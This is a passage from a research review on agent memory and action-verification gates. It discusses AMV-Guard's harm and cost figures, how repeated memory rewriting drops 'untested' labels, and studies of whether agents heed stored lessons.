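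| Loss if the address is wrong | Act now | Check first | Abstain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.00 | Act |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 | Check |
| 100 | 10.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 | Abstain |

With a loss of 1, the agent would ship even if the check refuted the address, so checking is a waste. With a loss of 100, the agent would abstain even if the check confirmed the address, because a 1.2% chance of losing 100 is worse than abstaining. The check can change what the agent does only in the middle case.

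The same reasoning applies to the grant proposal. The agent should check the page rule, because a budget in the wrong format could disqualify the proposal and reading the guidelines takes only a minute. It could also email the foundation to ask whether length caused the March rejection, but it doesn't need to wait for the answer, because the new guidelines require a three-page budget either way. The agent has no way to check the advice about the impact story, so it can only follow it or ignore it.

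The researchers tested AMV-Guard in ToolSandbox, a simulation in which agents send messages and change phone settings. They compared it with three simpler policies, including one that used the same estimates but didn't reconsider its choice of checks after each result.

| Policy | Harmful actions allowed | Average cost of checks | Cases in which it approved an action | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
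| Always act | 66.7% | 0 | 100% | 68.2% |
| Check everything possible | 23.7% | 1.98 | 62.7% | 74.6% |
| Fixed choice of checks | 0% | 1.84 | 38.8% | 72.3% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 44.2% | 73.9% |

Checking everything still allowed many harmful actions, because some checks were unreliable and the policy didn't weigh the risk that remained after them. AMV-Guard spent a third less on checks than the fixed policy and was equally safe by this measure, at 0%. But that figure excludes cases where the agent had already proposed the wrong action. When these are included, 7.0% of AMV-Guard's runs ended in harm.

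A simplified version of the gate did less well on AppWorld, where 7.9% of cases ended in a harmful action that the gate had approved. The agent completed 28.0% of tasks with the gate and 35.5% without it, although harm of any kind fell from 19.5% to 10.0%. These figures are imprecise because there were only 100 different tasks.

The gate also can't check a premise it fails to list. In separate tests with unfamiliar tools, unfamiliar subjects and loosely worded requests, it missed 4% to 8% of the critical premises and allowed harmful actions in 8% to 15% of cases. Lessons written in free text may lead to similar errors.

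The gate's performance also depends on the estimates and losses it is given. When the researchers replaced its statistical estimates with raw confidence scores, it approved 99% of the proposed actions, and 65.8% of cases ended in harm. The statistical estimates came from training cases with known outcomes, and the grant-writing agent has no such cases for its judgments. In another test, the gate allowed no harmful actions when the researchers set the loss high, but allowed them in 64.2% of cases when they set it to medium. To set the loss for the grant-writing agent, someone at the charity would have to decide how bad a disqualified proposal is.

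The papers on Tether, PACMI, StateGraph and AMV-Guard all have the same first author, Yiqi Wang, so tests by other groups would be useful.

### How rewriting removes labels

Many agents periodically have a model rewrite or merge their memories. This can easily drop a word such as "planned" or "untested." In one conversation from *Memory Is a Derivation*, a user had modified a car's engine and suspension and was learning about body modifications. The memory recorded all three as work on the car. Another memory described a continuing collaboration as new.

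The researchers also tracked memories through repeated rewriting. They counted how often an event's recorded status (planned, uncertain or realised) changed, and how often its recorded time changed.

| Model | Changed status, first version | Changed status, round four | Changed timing, first version | Changed timing, round four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 15.8% | 78.1% | 8.4% | 69.7% |
| Qwen | 12.0% | 92.6% | 7.0% | 91.1% |

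The paper calls these trends descriptive because the set of memories, the amount of cited evidence and the writer's settings also changed between rounds. The figures don't show how much of the change came from rewriting, and they concern events rather than advice. But "untested" qualifies a lesson much as "planned" qualifies an event, so rewriting could drop it too. If each rewrite keeps the "untested" label 90% of the time, only 35% of lessons would still have it after ten rewrites.

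The obvious remedy is to keep the status in a separate field that the rewriting model cannot change. The software copies this field unchanged and adds the status to the text whenever it shows the lesson to an agent. Only certain events, such as a failed claim or a new trial, can change the status.

Protecting a lesson's status field doesn't stop a model from rewording the judgment next to it. The model could still turn "may help with this foundation" into "helps with foundations" and leave "supported" beside a claim that nobody has tested. The software should therefore keep the original text and treat any change of meaning as a new, untested judgment. If it merges two lessons, the result should have the weaker of their statuses. A lesson written from a new trajectory also needs links to the lessons that were in the prompt, or untested advice could be mistaken for a new finding.

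Some statuses are also better worked out when the agent reads the memory than stored permanently. Tether normally works them out at that point. Storing its "null" verdicts instead raised unsafe publications among objects with a failed dependency from 0.3% to 2.0%. The models that later updated the memory were given verdicts that appeared in no conversation, and they left more failed objects marked as passing.

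Overwriting old values also does harm. PACMI, which keeps the old text, correctly answered every question about the past in its tests, while a system that rewrote memories in place answered only 42% correctly.

### Whether agents heed lessons and labels

Labels help only if agents use them, and agents may ignore much of the lesson itself. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how changing the contents of agents' memories affected their success. Removing ReasoningBank's lessons made Gemini-2.5-Flash less successful on all four groups of WebArena tasks. But replacing the lessons with irrelevant text or strings of symbols made little difference, and sometimes success rose slightly. Part of the benefit may therefore come from having some text in that place, regardless of its content. Agents depended much more on raw trajectories,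 and replacing those with unrelated ones sharply reduced success on most tasks.

Success rates are an imperfect measure of whether an agent used a lesson, because a lesson can change what the agent does without changing how often it succeeds. Other studies also found clear effects from lessons that bore directly on the agent's next choice. In Nakayashiki's study, models chose a worse tool after reading a lesson about a chance failure, and on AppWorld, correct skills helped an agent far more than incorrect ones. Zhao and colleagues say that agents ignore lessons partly because the lessons are vague, and also because the model focuses on the current attempt or can already do the task without help. A specific lesson such as "Keep the budget to one page" is probably harder to ignore than a vague one such as "write clearly".

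They also sorted the cases in which an agent succeeded without lessons but failed with them. Some lessons distracted the agent. In other cases, the agent relied on wrong assumptions from a lesson or jumped to a conclusion without checking. A "provisional" label might help with the last two problems, which made up 55% to 81% of these failures for Gemini, depending on the website. For Qwen3-32B, they made up only 21% to 38%, and most of its failures were distractions. A label won't stop a lesson from being distracting, so the software should leave out lessons that don't fit the task.

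The best evidence that agents respond to a status comes from Tether. When a dependency had failed, Tether showed nearly all of the affected verdicts as "null", and the agent made 0.92 to 0.98 checks per object, compared with 0.15 for objects unaffected by any failure. But the prompt explained what the values meant, and each check took a single tool call.

In PACMI, labels seemed to matter less. The system labels each memory with a status such as "needs verification" and uses the status to rank search results. Removing the statuses from retrieval lowered accuracy only from 99% to 97%. A separate step checks each question for outdated assumptions and gives the model both the old fact and the current one. Without that step, accuracy fell to 83%. Labels had little chance to help in this test, because the agent usually saw the new evidence anyway.

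None of these studies gave agents the same advice with and without a "provisional" label. Researchers could adapt Nakayashiki's tool-choice task to test the label's effect. They could mark the same lesson "confirmed" or "provisional", or leave it unlabelled, and make its advice right in half the cases. A useful label would make agents follow wrong advice less often without making them ignore good advice.

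For now, it seems sensible to state what the agent should do with advice of each status, as Tether's prompt did, because the word "untested" alone doesn't make that clear. For the impact story, the instruction could be to follow the advice unless it conflicts with the guidelines or the charity's director objects, and to record which opening was used. The withdrawn budget advice shouldn't be in the prompt.
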